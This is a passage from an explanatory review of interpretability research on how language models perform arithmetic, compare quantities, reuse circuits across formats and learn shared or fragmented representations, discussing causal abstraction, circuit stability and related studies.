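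The accounts now agree that the models studied work on size and remainders in parallel in a single pass and combine them late, instead of adding column by column. The helix also seems to be an incomplete description, because Claude 3.5 Haiku uses features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, which a short list of periodic waves can't describe. Nikankin and colleagues likewise regard wave-like features as one part of a more varied mechanism.

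It is still unclear whether the models combine the two numbers by rotation or by lookup. Rotating the representation of 36 until it matches 37 would not distinguish the two, because the answer should rise by 1 under either account. A complete lookup table also has the right entry for 37. Errors may be more informative. A bad table entry for 6 and 9 should affect only sums with those last digits, whereas numbers badly spaced around the circle should make many sums slightly less reliable.

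### Comparing quantities with units

For addition, researchers have mostly looked for heuristics after opening the model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* instead sets out rival accounts in advance and asks which one predicts the model better. It uses questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". If $r$ is the numeral and $s$ is the size of the unit in metres, an exact method can use the sign of

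$$\log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s_1 - \log s_2$$

In base-10 logarithms, the difference between the numerals in this example is 1.96 and that between the units is −2. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. All seven models tested, from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, were less accurate when the quantities were close. In one test, accuracy was 100 per cent when one quantity was ten to a hundred times the other, but 75 to 79 per cent when they differed by a factor of less than about 1.6.

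This alone does not show that the models use heuristics, because an exact method with some noise would also fail most often on close comparisons. The researchers therefore fitted simple formulas to the strength of each model's preference for one answer. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the formulas explained these shares of the variance:

| What the formula uses | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
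|---|---|---|
| The exact total above | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Each quantity on a common scale, compared with fixed thresholds | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| The exact numeral and unit differences | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The crude formula in the last row considers which number and which unit is larger, but not by how much. When comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, it counts one cue for 110 cm (the larger number) and one for 1.2 m (the larger unit). Yet it predicted the model's preferences best, especially in close comparisons. The researchers repeated the test with small neural networks, in case more flexible formulas changed the ranking. Number and unit differences still predicted the model's preferences in close comparisons much better than the alternatives did.

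### Causal abstraction and its limits

The study's second test intervenes on the model, using causal abstraction, the standard that Méloux and colleagues applied to their XOR network. This gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network implements an algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm with its intermediate variables, along with a mapping that states which part of the network's activation holds each variable. The test then makes the same swap in both:

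1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give one variable the value it has on the source input.
3. Run the network on the base input, and replace the part of its activation that holds this variable with the corresponding part from the source.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Suppose the base is "110 cm or 1.2 m" and the source is "5 cm or 3 cm". The unit difference is −2 in the base and 0 in the source. Replacing the base's unit difference with the source's changes the algorithm's total from 1.96 − 2 to 1.96 + 0, so the network should now answer 110 cm instead of 1.2 m.

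The researchers learned the mapping by training a rotation of the activation space so that each variable had its own block of dimensions. They compared an algorithm that works out the numeral and unit differences with one that first converts each quantity to a common scale. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the first algorithm's predictions matched the model's output on 89 per cent of swaps and the second's on 81 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement fell to about chance when they used untrained rotations or exchanged the source inputs meant for the two variables.

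These interventions support the idea that the model computes the numeral and unit differences separately, but they don't test whether it uses heuristics or exact calculation. The first algorithm adds the exact differences, and the second groups the same four terms in a different order, so both are right on every comparison. The evidence that the model uses the differences coarsely comes from the fitted formulas in the first test.

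A more general problem is that if the mapping can be any function, almost any algorithm will fit almost any network that represents its inputs distinctly. Suppose a network has memorised every sum of a number from 0 to 9 and a number from 0 to 10. It gives each sum an arbitrary code and uses the code to look up the answer, which is between 0 and 19. Someone could claim that the network works out the tens digit and the last digit separately, and supply a mapping that translates each code into those two digits.

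If we swap the tens digit from 8 + 6 into 3 + 4, the algorithm predicts 17. The mapping turns "tens digit 1, last digit 7" back into the code for some sum with that answer, such as 9 + 8, and the network looks up 17. Every other swap works too. With a different mapping, an algorithm that uses the remainders on division by 4 and by 5 would also pass, since those remainders together identify each number from 0 to 19. In both cases the mapping computes the variables, and the network only looks up the answer.

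Limiting the mapping to rotations makes a false match much harder to get, since a rotation cannot look anything up. But researchers then have to assume that the network stores its variables along straight directions, and a network that stored them differently could fail the test while using the algorithm. Researchers who allow a more flexible mapping should also train one on a network that cannot do the task. If that mapping scores well too, the score is weak evidence about the original network. Even with a restricted mapping, several algorithms may fit, as happened with the XOR network.

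### Do heuristics rule out an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with neither robust algorithms nor memorisation. One can set out the argument against an algorithm like this:

1. A small set of neurons produces the answers.
2. Each of these neurons applies a partial rule.
3. The model only adds up their separate contributions.
4. A sum of partial rules is not an algorithm.

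The ablations support the first premise well, at least for numbers up to 300. The second is largely right, although the researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, and some matches may be loose. The third is weaker because, as the researchers say, neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers instead of making an answer more likely. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features form a sequence in which each stage depends on the one before.

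The fourth premise is false as a general claim, because finding partial rules in a network's parts does not show that the whole lacks a procedure. "Leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" is a partial rule, but together with the remainder on division by 13 it identifies one number below 91. In the modular addition network, each frequency gives only an ambiguous score, and the network adds these scores to get almost every sum right. The quantity study defines a heuristic as a cue that, used alone, gives the wrong answer in some cases. The numeral difference and the unit difference both fit this definition, yet their exact sum is the correct rule.

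A defender of the argument can reply that an algorithm has to be right across a stated range, while a bag of heuristics need not be. The question then becomes how much of the range the parts cover and where they fail, rather than what they look like. Llama3-8B was right on 97 per cent of sums of two numbers from 0 to 300, which leaves about 2,700 errors among 90,601 sums. It was right 84 per cent of the time in multiplication. These results rule out a perfectly executed procedure.

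The model could still be following a procedure with some noise, so it also matters which sums it gets wrong. A model that adds by columns but sometimes loses a carry should give answers that are too low, and only on sums that need a carry. A model that combines a rough estimate of the sum with a last digit should sometimes be off by exactly 10, in either direction, when the estimate is too far off. A model that uses a collection of rules with gaps should fail where few rules apply, but Nikankin and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it. Their results fit a mechanism whose parts cover the range of sums but sometimes combine too weakly, though 100 sums are too few to be sure.

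The conclusion also covers a limited set of models. Llama 3 treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has no direct access to the digits that column addition requires. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that tokenize each digit separately might work differently.

Their evidence also concerns answers given in a single pass, and a model that writes out its working can use other methods. In the quantity study, for example, Qwen3-4B-Thinking converted 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm. The model could use that result in its answer, whereas Claude's account of carrying the 1 came after its answer and could not have affected it.

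## Predicting success and failure on new inputs

Researchers usually find a circuit using prompts that the model answers correctly, so they already know what the circuit has to explain. Predicting which new inputs the model will get right is a separate and harder test, because the prediction can be wrong.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They started with tasks for which researchers had at least a partial algorithm and knew where the model stores one of the algorithm's intermediate values. For each new prompt, they copied that value into several prompts that the model answers correctly, which is the kind of swap used in causal abstraction. They predicted a right answer if the model's outputs after the swap mostly matched the algorithm's, and a wrong one otherwise.

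The researchers scored each forecasting method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On ordinary indirect-object sentences, the internal method scored 0.999 and the model's confidence scored 0.935. When the names came from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98 to 83 per cent. Confidence then scored only 0.767, while the internal method still scored 0.997. The internal method was the best predictor on 8 of 10 sets of altered prompts. On ordinary exam questions, where researchers knew much less about the mechanism, confidence did slightly better (0.810 against 0.785).

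Some locations in early layers had strong causal effects but poorly predicted whether the model would answer correctly, probably because the model computes those values equally well when its final answer is wrong. A variable can therefore be part of the computation without helping to predict errors.

### Sums in digits and in words

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) test reuse most directly in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 2,000 addition and subtraction problems of two or three numbers each. Every problem appeared in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. If a model solves both kinds of problem with the same circuit, how much it uses its digit circuit should predict how well it does on words.

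To find the circuits, the researchers paired each problem with a copy in which every plus became a minus and vice versa. They then scored each MLP neuron at the last position by how much it moved the model from its own answer to the copy towards its own answer to the original, whether or not those answers were correct. If a model answers 60 to forty-four plus twenty-two and 20 to forty-four minus twenty-two, the method looks for neurons that make it favour 60 over 20. Using the correct answers, 66 and 22, would have picked out neurons that could favour the right answer, but the model may not rely on those neurons when it gets the problem wrong.

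The 1 per cent of neurons with the highest average scores on problems in digits form the digit circuit, $S$. For a single problem in words, the loading measures how much these neurons contribute:

$$\text{loading} = \sum_{i\in S}\bigl(a_i(x)-a_i(x')\bigr)\,\nabla_i M$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $x'$ is the copy with the signs changed, and $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. $M$ is the model's preference between its two answers, scaled to be 0 on the copy and 1 on the original.

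| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | Median correlation of loading with correctness, across problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

The overlaps are well above the 0.005 or so expected by chance. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit are also in the other. Models did better on formats with more overlap, and models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English and Spanish.

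Both patterns could have another cause. Models are usually trained on far more English than Italian, and a generally stronger model may have both higher accuracy and more overlap. These alternatives are less likely to explain the correlations across problems, which compare problems within one model and one format. Those correlations were significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. Problem difficulty could still explain part of them if longer problems both reduce loading and cause more errors.

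The scores are linear estimates, so the researchers also patched the digit circuit directly. While a model read the copy with the signs changed, they set the circuit's neurons to their activations on the original. The patch shifted the model's preference more on problems it normally solved than on problems it normally got wrong. This was true in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and the relationship was much stronger than for random neurons from the same layers.

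Low loading predicts failure more reliably than high loading predicts success. A model almost always got the problem wrong when it hardly used its digit circuit. When it used the circuit heavily, it was more likely to be right but still often failed. This makes sense if the circuit is only one of several steps. For example, the model might misread "quarantaquattro" before the circuit acts, or fail to turn a correct result into Italian words afterwards.

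Some of this asymmetry may reflect how often the models fail. For a model with the median accuracy, predicting failure on every Italian problem would be right 93 per cent of the time. To remove this effect, de Varda and colleagues built new sets of problems for Llama-3.1-8B, of which the model answered 80 per cent correctly in every format. Loading on the digit circuit still correlated with correctness, at 0.30 to 0.38. A circuit built only from problems in digits that the model got wrong had almost no predictive value. Circuits from any of the four formats predicted success in all the others, as expected if the formats use a common arithmetic circuit to different degrees.

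Entropy, a simpler measure than loading, often predicts errors better. It measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are just before it answers, and like loading it needs no answer key. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy accounted for 11.9 per cent of the variance in correctness in English, 20.4 per cent in Spanish and 11.1 per cent in Italian, compared with 11.0, 5.3 and 6.0 per cent for loading. Loading did at least as well as two probes trained to predict errors on problems written in digits, although probes trained on problems written in words might have done better. Entropy is probably the better starting point for someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust, but loading adds some independent information and links the error to a particular part of the model.

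The researchers acknowledge that finding shared units does not show what procedure those units carry out. The shared neurons might add the numbers, or they might mostly represent the result. The experiments that repaired failures by copying activations between formats leave the same question open. The researchers also have no theory of when the relationship should hold.

### Does one circuit cover the whole task?

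A model can also change its computation within a single format, for instance when the numbers get longer. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes a measure of this called circuit stability. The researcher divides a task into subtasks and scores every edge in the model by how much performance changes without it. This gives each subtask $s$ a "soft circuit" $c_s$, a list of scores with no cut-off for which edges belong. The similarity $K$ of two soft circuits is the rank correlation of their scores, which is 1 if the edges come in the same order of importance. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if

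$$\inf_{\mathcal S\in \mathbf P}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s'\sim\mathcal S}\bigl[K(c_s,c_{s'})\bigr] > \varepsilon$$

$\mathbf P$ contains the ways of dividing the task that the researcher wants to consider. For each one, the average similarity between two randomly drawn subtasks must exceed $\varepsilon$.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, using 64 subtasks, one for each pairing of number lengths from one to eight digits. Linking subtasks whose circuits correlated at 0.6 or higher produced roughly five groups. In one group the two numbers had the same length, and in another their lengths differed by one digit. The remaining groups had a much longer first number, a much longer second number, or a one-digit second number.

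Sums with the longer number first and sums with the shorter number first fell into different groups, though a model that fully used the fact that order doesn't matter in addition should treat them alike. Gemma got 70 per cent of sums right when it added a two-digit number to a six-digit one, and 47 per cent when the two-digit number came first. It got 67 per cent right with two six-digit numbers, but 22 per cent when the second number had seven digits. It also did better with two eight-digit numbers (22 per cent) than with an eight-digit and a seven-digit number (6 per cent). Separate circuits for equal and unequal lengths might explain that, but a gradual loss of accuracy with length would not.

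In these results, differences between circuits correspond to differences in accuracy. They are weaker evidence that circuits can predict accuracy on new inputs, because Sun extracted the circuits from the same 64 subtasks that the accuracy test covered. A stronger test would be to find circuits for numbers of up to six digits and use them to predict errors on longer numbers. The number of groups also depends on the threshold. At 0.4 all the subtasks form a single group, and close to 1 each forms its own group.

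Whether more stability is better depends on the task. In expressions that contain only "not", "True" and "False", adding brackets never changes the answer. The small model phi-1.5 still used significantly different circuits with and without brackets, and its performance fell by 40 per cent when Sun added them. In expressions with "and" or "or", brackets can change the answer, so a good model should process the two versions differently. Phi-1.5 did, and adding brackets affected its performance much less.

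In a third experiment, two larger models judged whether statements about sport were plausible. This time Sun split the questions at random, so circuit stability measured how much the circuit varied between samples rather than between kinds of problem. Prompting the models to reason step by step increased both their accuracy and their circuit stability, but this doesn't show that one increase caused the other.

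Like an overlap figure, the measure cannot detect when different parts of a model carry out the same procedure. Sun considers this an advantage, arguing that a model without duplicate mechanisms is simpler and should generalise better.

### Testing rules from the outside

Researchers often have no access to a model's activations, but they can still choose inputs on which pattern completion and rule-following should give different outputs. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* gave models descriptions of rules for invented languages, but no examples of correct output. It collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five model set-ups, including GPT-4o and Qwen3 with and without its "thinking" mode.

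One rule used letter pairs that are rare in English. A model might produce these pairs just because they appear in the prompt, so a control prompt listed them but asked for an ordinary English story. In GPT-4o's responses to the control prompt, the rare pairs made up a median of 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs. When the prompt instead described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, the median was 57 per cent. The presence of the pairs in the prompt therefore explains little of GPT-4o's behaviour. The base version of Llama 3, which was not trained to follow instructions, did not reliably distinguish between the two prompts.

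Another rule required the models to add a second, irrelevant verb to each verb and mark it with "-qw". A stricter version required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning. This made the pairs of verbs less similar in all five set-ups, although words that appear together in ordinary text tend to be related. The hardest task was a translation with about 17 constraints, whose answer used digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 in thinking mode had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65 out of 1. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for two other models.

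The researchers also searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, a handful of times and in unrelated contexts. Word statistics from the corpora predicted the start of the right translation for only one of 12 versions of the prompts. GPT-4o's training data is not public, so the researchers cannot rule out that the model had seen something similar, but direct recall of such odd answers is very unlikely.

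Passing these tests is good evidence that a model isn't relying on memorised strings or local word statistics. It is much weaker evidence that the model uses a general procedure rather than a collection of heuristics, because both can produce the right output. Failures are ambiguous too, since a model may represent a rule correctly but be unable to write its answer in the required form.

An internal test can locate the step at which a model applies such a rule. In *Test, then Route* (2026), the prompt stated a condition that determined whether the model should answer "dog" or "cat". The conditions included whether a number was above a threshold, whether it was one of 2, 3, 5 and 7, and whether a word began with a vowel. For each kind of condition, there was a middle layer where patching in another prompt's result for whether the condition held always flipped the answer, while a control patch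 had almost no effect. The model therefore determines whether the condition holds before it chooses a label, which correct answers alone could not show. Because the researchers located this step separately for each kind of condition, the result shows that the model follows a similar sequence of steps, but not necessarily that it uses the same units.

### Familiar problems with new names and numbers

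A well-known behavioural test changes the details of problems that a model may have seen in training. The 2024 benchmark GSM-Symbolic contains 50 versions of each of 100 school mathematics problems, with different names and numbers. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the new versions, and the benchmark's creators concluded that language models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models, using statistics that account for differences in problem difficulty. Only 8 models showed a significant difference between the old and new versions. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, and adjusting for this removed the effect in 4 of these models. The general conclusion therefore went well beyond the evidence, although a non-significant result does not prove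 that a model is unaffected, especially with just 100 original problems.

Different prompts suggested different causes for the remaining failures:

- Phi-2 no longer had the problem when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, so it probably had trouble with larger numbers.
- Gemma-2b improved on the new versions, relative to the old ones, when the worked examples began by listing the known quantities. It may have had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what.
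- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B showed the effect only with the original prompt wording, and larger numbers did not explain it. Długosz and colleagues attribute this to patterns learned from training data.

The same drop in accuracy can come from poor arithmetic, poor bookkeeping or memorisation. The researchers treat their diagnoses as hypotheses and say that confirming them would require methods such as activation patching.

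Changes in wording affect newer models much less. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, reworded the same 100 problems without changing the numbers. o4-mini scored 0.965 on the reworded problems, compared with 0.980 on the originals, and gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.917, compared with 0.943. Adding irrelevant sentences had little effect on either model. Both models date from 2025, and the leading models have improved since, so the drops reported in 2024 are a poor guide to how current models perform.

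When a problem rested on an impossible premise, the two models pointed this out in only 7 to 8 per cent of cases. Otherwise, they usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. A model that answers reworded problems correctly can carry out the calculation in many contexts, but it may not check whether the calculation makes sense in them.

### Looking inside for a grammatical rule

Good behaviour can also hide uncertainty about what a model has learned. Language models usually choose the right German word for "the", which depends on the noun's gender and its grammatical case:

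| | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | der | das | die |
| Accusative | den | das | die |
| Dative | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive | des | des | der |

A model could choose an article by representing gender and case and combining them, or by associating each article with particular contexts. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) looked for evidence of both in six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They trained small changes to a model's weights to replace one article with another for a given gender and case while leaving other combinations alone. If the model follows the grammar, the effects should stay within that combination or extend to grammatically related ones. If it links articles to contexts, the effects may spread wherever the same article appears.

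One change to GermanBERT pushed the model from "der" toward "die" in the feminine genitive, as if the noun were in the accusative. It raised the probability of "die" there by 1.85 percentage points. The probability also rose by 0.66 points in the masculine nominative, which uses "der" too but is unrelated to the difference between the feminine cases. On text without articles, it rose by 0.18 points. The effects were small because the researchers limited each change to protect the model's general performance.

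Other changes produced some effects that followed the grammar and some that followed the word. The largest model, a version of Llama, lacked the clearest signs of spillover in the main example. The researchers also compared the 1,000 weights that each change affected most. For changes between the same two articles, the highest overlap between any two sets averaged 75 to 90 per cent, depending on the articles, compared with 38.9 per cent in a control group whose changes involved different articles.

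Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. Their control group doesn't exclude another explanation, that a model works out gender and case by a rule and then uses one shared set of weights to produce the word "der". Changing those weights would affect every use of "der" while leaving the rule intact, and articles with different forms would not share them. The results count against a model with entirely separate machinery for each combination of gender and case. A more direct test for a rule would be to change the model's representation of a noun's gender and check whether the article changes correctly in all four cases.

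*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether a circuit that matches verbs to singular or plural subjects extends to new words. The researchers tried it with 13 pairs of nouns and 36 pairs of verbs that were not in their original word lists. With the new verbs, intervening on the circuit still moved the model's preference 85 per cent of the way to the value it should have. The circuit also worked on five of six altered sentence patterns, but not on the one with an adverb after the distracting noun. The known circuit doesn't account for the model's choice of verb in that pattern, though the model may still choose the right verb.

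## What training tends to produce: shared or fragmented computations

If training usually leads a model to store a computation once and use it everywhere, reuse is more likely to begin with, so a claim of reuse needs less evidence than it would if training usually left several partial copies. Researchers have proposed hypotheses in both directions, mostly based on experiments with small networks.

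### Fractured and entangled representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to develop fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. It is entangled if behaviours that ought to be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has a single function for each key capability and keeps independent capabilities separate.

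The two faults can occur separately. Suppose a model has to count bricks in some texts and apples in others:

| | The kind of object doesn't affect the count | The kind of object affects the count |
|---|---|---|
| One counter for all objects | Unified and factored | Unified but entangled |
| A separate counter for each kind | Fractured but factored | Fractured and entangled |

A fractured model can still count everything correctly, but it is at a disadvantage when it has to learn something new. If it does arithmetic separately for calculus and for physics, a better method it learns in calculus won't help it in physics.

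### The same skull from two networks

The main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. The site showed the user 15 pictures, the user picked one or more as parents, and the software altered the parents' networks to make the next generation. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

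Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent to output the same picture, which it did almost perfectly. They could draw each neuron's activations as a picture, because the only inputs are positions in the picture, and so see how each network builds up the skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, all 12 layers before the output show an irregular patchwork, and only the output is symmetric.

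The researchers also varied individual weights. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The researchers then checked whether the trained network had the same structure spread across many neurons, where changing single weights would not reveal it. They combined the neurons' activations in other ways and changed the weights in random directions, but the difference remained. They found similar differences for two other pictures.

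This shows that two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still be organised very differently, but it is much weaker evidence about what training on text produces. The trained network was trained on every pixel of a single picture, so representing the symmetry had no benefit. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might represent the two sides as one pattern, but they did not test this.

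Picbreeder's selection method may also explain part of the result. Users chose among altered copies of a network, so they tended to keep networks that produced orderly pictures when altered. The test of individual weights measures nearly the same property, which gradient descent did not select for.

Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the order of learning. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything that looked like a skull, so later changes could build on it. Because a language model learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time, it may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to use.

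### How far this extends to language models

The direct evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed in all three attempts to do the same with the words of a sentence.

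Separate procedures would explain these contrasts, but other explanations are possible. In the sentence task, GPT-4o changed "I am" to "You are" or "We are", although it should have left the second word alone. It may have used the same replacement procedure as for numbers and then corrected the grammar, which a list of numbers doesn't have. In that case, replacement would be entangled with grammar but not fractured into separate procedures.

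When a failure disappears in a newer model, the model may have unified the computation, or it may have learned enough separate cases to hide the problem. Kumar and colleagues make this reasonable point, but it means that success on familiar tasks can't count against their hypothesis. They expect fragmentation to do the most damage where training data is sparse.

They also cite research on models' internal computations, including heuristics for arithmetic and the parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. Neither is good evidence of fracture, because partial rules can work together as one procedure, and Claude uses at least one of its addition features in several contexts. A network trained on the board game Othello is a better example. One of its rules updates squares B4, C4 and D4 after a move on A4, although the same principle applies everywhere on the board. If the network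 has a separate rule like this for each position, it has split one principle into many rules.

Thomas (2025) argues for the same conclusion on theoretical grounds in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*. Many internal arrangements can fit the same observations, and training a model only to predict those observations puts little pressure on it to adopt a modular one. But the paper reports no experiments, and we can't infer from weak pressure towards modularity how often models end up without it.

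### Training a network to be more regular

If ordinary training produces disorganised networks, an additional training goal might help. Some of the same researchers have tested this. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small autoencoder alongside the main network. The autoencoder has to compress the main network's activations into as few as two numbers and then reconstruct them. The main network minimises

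$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the autoencoder's average squared error. The weight $\lambda(t)$ starts at zero and then rises, so that the main network can begin to learn its task first. The autoencoder learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best. If it learned from all of them, it would adapt to the irregular ones, and the main network would have less reason to change them.

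This produced neurons with more symmetric activations on a butterfly image from Picbreeder, though the results varied with the random starting weights. One version also had many redundant neurons, so a more regular network can still store the same pattern more than once.

Sheppard and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible problems. They recorded how many training steps it needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the other half. The table gives the median of eight runs, with and without weight decay:

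| What the added loss applied to | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| Each attention connection, across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (two runs never got there) |
| All attention connections in a layer, one problem at a time | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| Each neuron, across problems | 48,000 (one run never got there) | Only one run got there |
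| All neurons in a layer, one problem at a time | 31,000 | 66,000 |

At best, the added loss reduced the number of training steps needed for learning by a factor of about 12 with weight decay and 114 without it. But each step takes more computation because a second network must also be trained. Part of the gain may come from forcing the activations into few dimensions alone. In one setting, an autoencoder with fixed random weights cut the median learning time from 98,000 steps to 33,000.

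Ordinary training also reached 99 per cent accuracy in every run, and regular patterns gradually formed inside the network, much as in the modular addition network. On this task, the added loss mainly affected how soon the network found a general solution. The experiment doesn't show that large models remain fractured without such a loss, and Sheppard and colleagues have so far tried the method only on small networks.

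### The factored world hypothesis

There is also an argument for expecting orderly representations, based on how much space they save. Suppose that the next word in a text depends on the weather and on the speaker's mood, each of which has three possible states. A model that tracks the probability of every combination needs eight numbers, because there are nine combinations and their probabilities sum to one. If it tracks the weather and the mood separately, it needs only two numbers for each, or four in all. For $N$ parts with $d_1, \ldots, d_N$ states, the numbers of dimensions are

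$$\text{joint: } \prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } \sum_{n=1}^{N} (d_n - 1)$$

With five parts of three states each, the joint version needs 242 dimensions and the separate version needs 10. The separate version loses no information if the parts are independent given the text. If they are still correlated, it leaves out the correlation and its predictions get worse.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) propose that transformers are biased towards the separate version, even when the joint one would predict better. They call this the factored world hypothesis. To test it, they generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. Each combination of the processes' outputs had its own token, 432 in all, and nothing about a token showed that it stood for a combination.

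After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the transformer's residual stream. The theory predicted that this would take 10 dimensions if the model stored the five processes separately and 135 if it stored them jointly. The processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. A larger model, which had ample room to store them jointly, gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. A genuine token carries information about all five processes and a random one carries none, but the model can't distinguish them. Its best estimates for the five processes therefore become correlated, and storing them separately loses information. At every noise level, the model still moved toward separate storage early in training, compressing its activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. With little noise it stayed at about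 ten, but with more noise it gradually used more dimensions and its predictions improved.

These experiments are evidence against entanglement but provide little evidence about fracture. All five processes were active at every token, so no process appeared in separate contexts that might have led the model to store it twice. Shai and colleagues argue that large models should be under even more pressure to save dimensions, which is plausible, but they tested only small models on artificial data.

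### Contexts that share a mechanism

Christensen and colleagues extend the argument to computations that recur in different contexts. Suppose a model handles 20 contexts, each of which needs 5 dimensions of its own and the same 10-dimensional mechanism. Storing a separate copy of the mechanism for each context takes 20 × 15 = 300 dimensions, while storing it once takes 10 + 20 × 5 = 110.

The test used artificial data with three "functions" and eight "languages". A function was a statistical pattern in a string of symbols. In one function, every third symbol was usually the sum of the previous two, modulo 3. The language determined which tokens stood for the symbols. The sequences also contained runs of blank tokens, which carried no information about the function or the language.

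They trained two kinds of transformer on this data. One could attend only to the current position and the seven before it, and the other to the whole text. Both came within 0.001 nats of the best possible loss. The researchers then gave each model 36 tokens that revealed neither the function nor the language, followed by four blanks. They blocked attention to the 36 tokens and made two changes to the model's state at the blanks. The first change supplied a function and came only from examples in other languages. The second supplied a language and came only from examples of other functions.

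The model with limited attention then predicted tokens for the right combination in 99 per cent of trials, but the model with full attention did so in only 9 per cent. Two models can therefore predict equally well without both having a reusable state at a given position.

However, the second model may still have a shared representation, despite the 9 per cent result. A model with limited attention has to pass information along through the blanks, because the earlier tokens soon go out of reach. The second model can attend to those tokens directly from any later position. When the researchers blocked attention to the original 36 tokens, it passed only 8 per cent of trials, even when those tokens specified the right function and language. So it kept almost no information about the task at the blanks. It might still represent the function in a shared way at the earlier positions, and a fair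 test would have to make the changes there. The two models also had different numbers of layers, eight and four, so the attention limit may not be the only cause of the difference.

The successful transfers show that training on next-token prediction can produce a shared mechanism when the data contains one. But the languages in this experiment used the same tokens for four-fifths of their symbols, which probably made a shared mechanism easier to learn. Christensen and colleagues also say the experiment does not establish why large language models develop similar states.

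### Rules and exceptions in the same network

Some knowledge has to be stored piece by piece. An English speaker can form "jumped" from "jump" by a rule but has to memorise "went" as the past tense of "go". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses mathematically when one network can both learn a rule and memorise facts. In the model, each training example is a random vector with a label of +1 or −1. A simple rule determines most of the labels, and the rest are random "facts". The network has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the random labels.

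A simple linear model can't do both well. If it learned the rule perfectly, it would get half the facts wrong, since their labels have nothing to do with the rule. More flexible models can do both, and kernel regression shows how. It compares a new input with every training example and adds up weighted similarities. One similarity function that Farné and colleagues use is

$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

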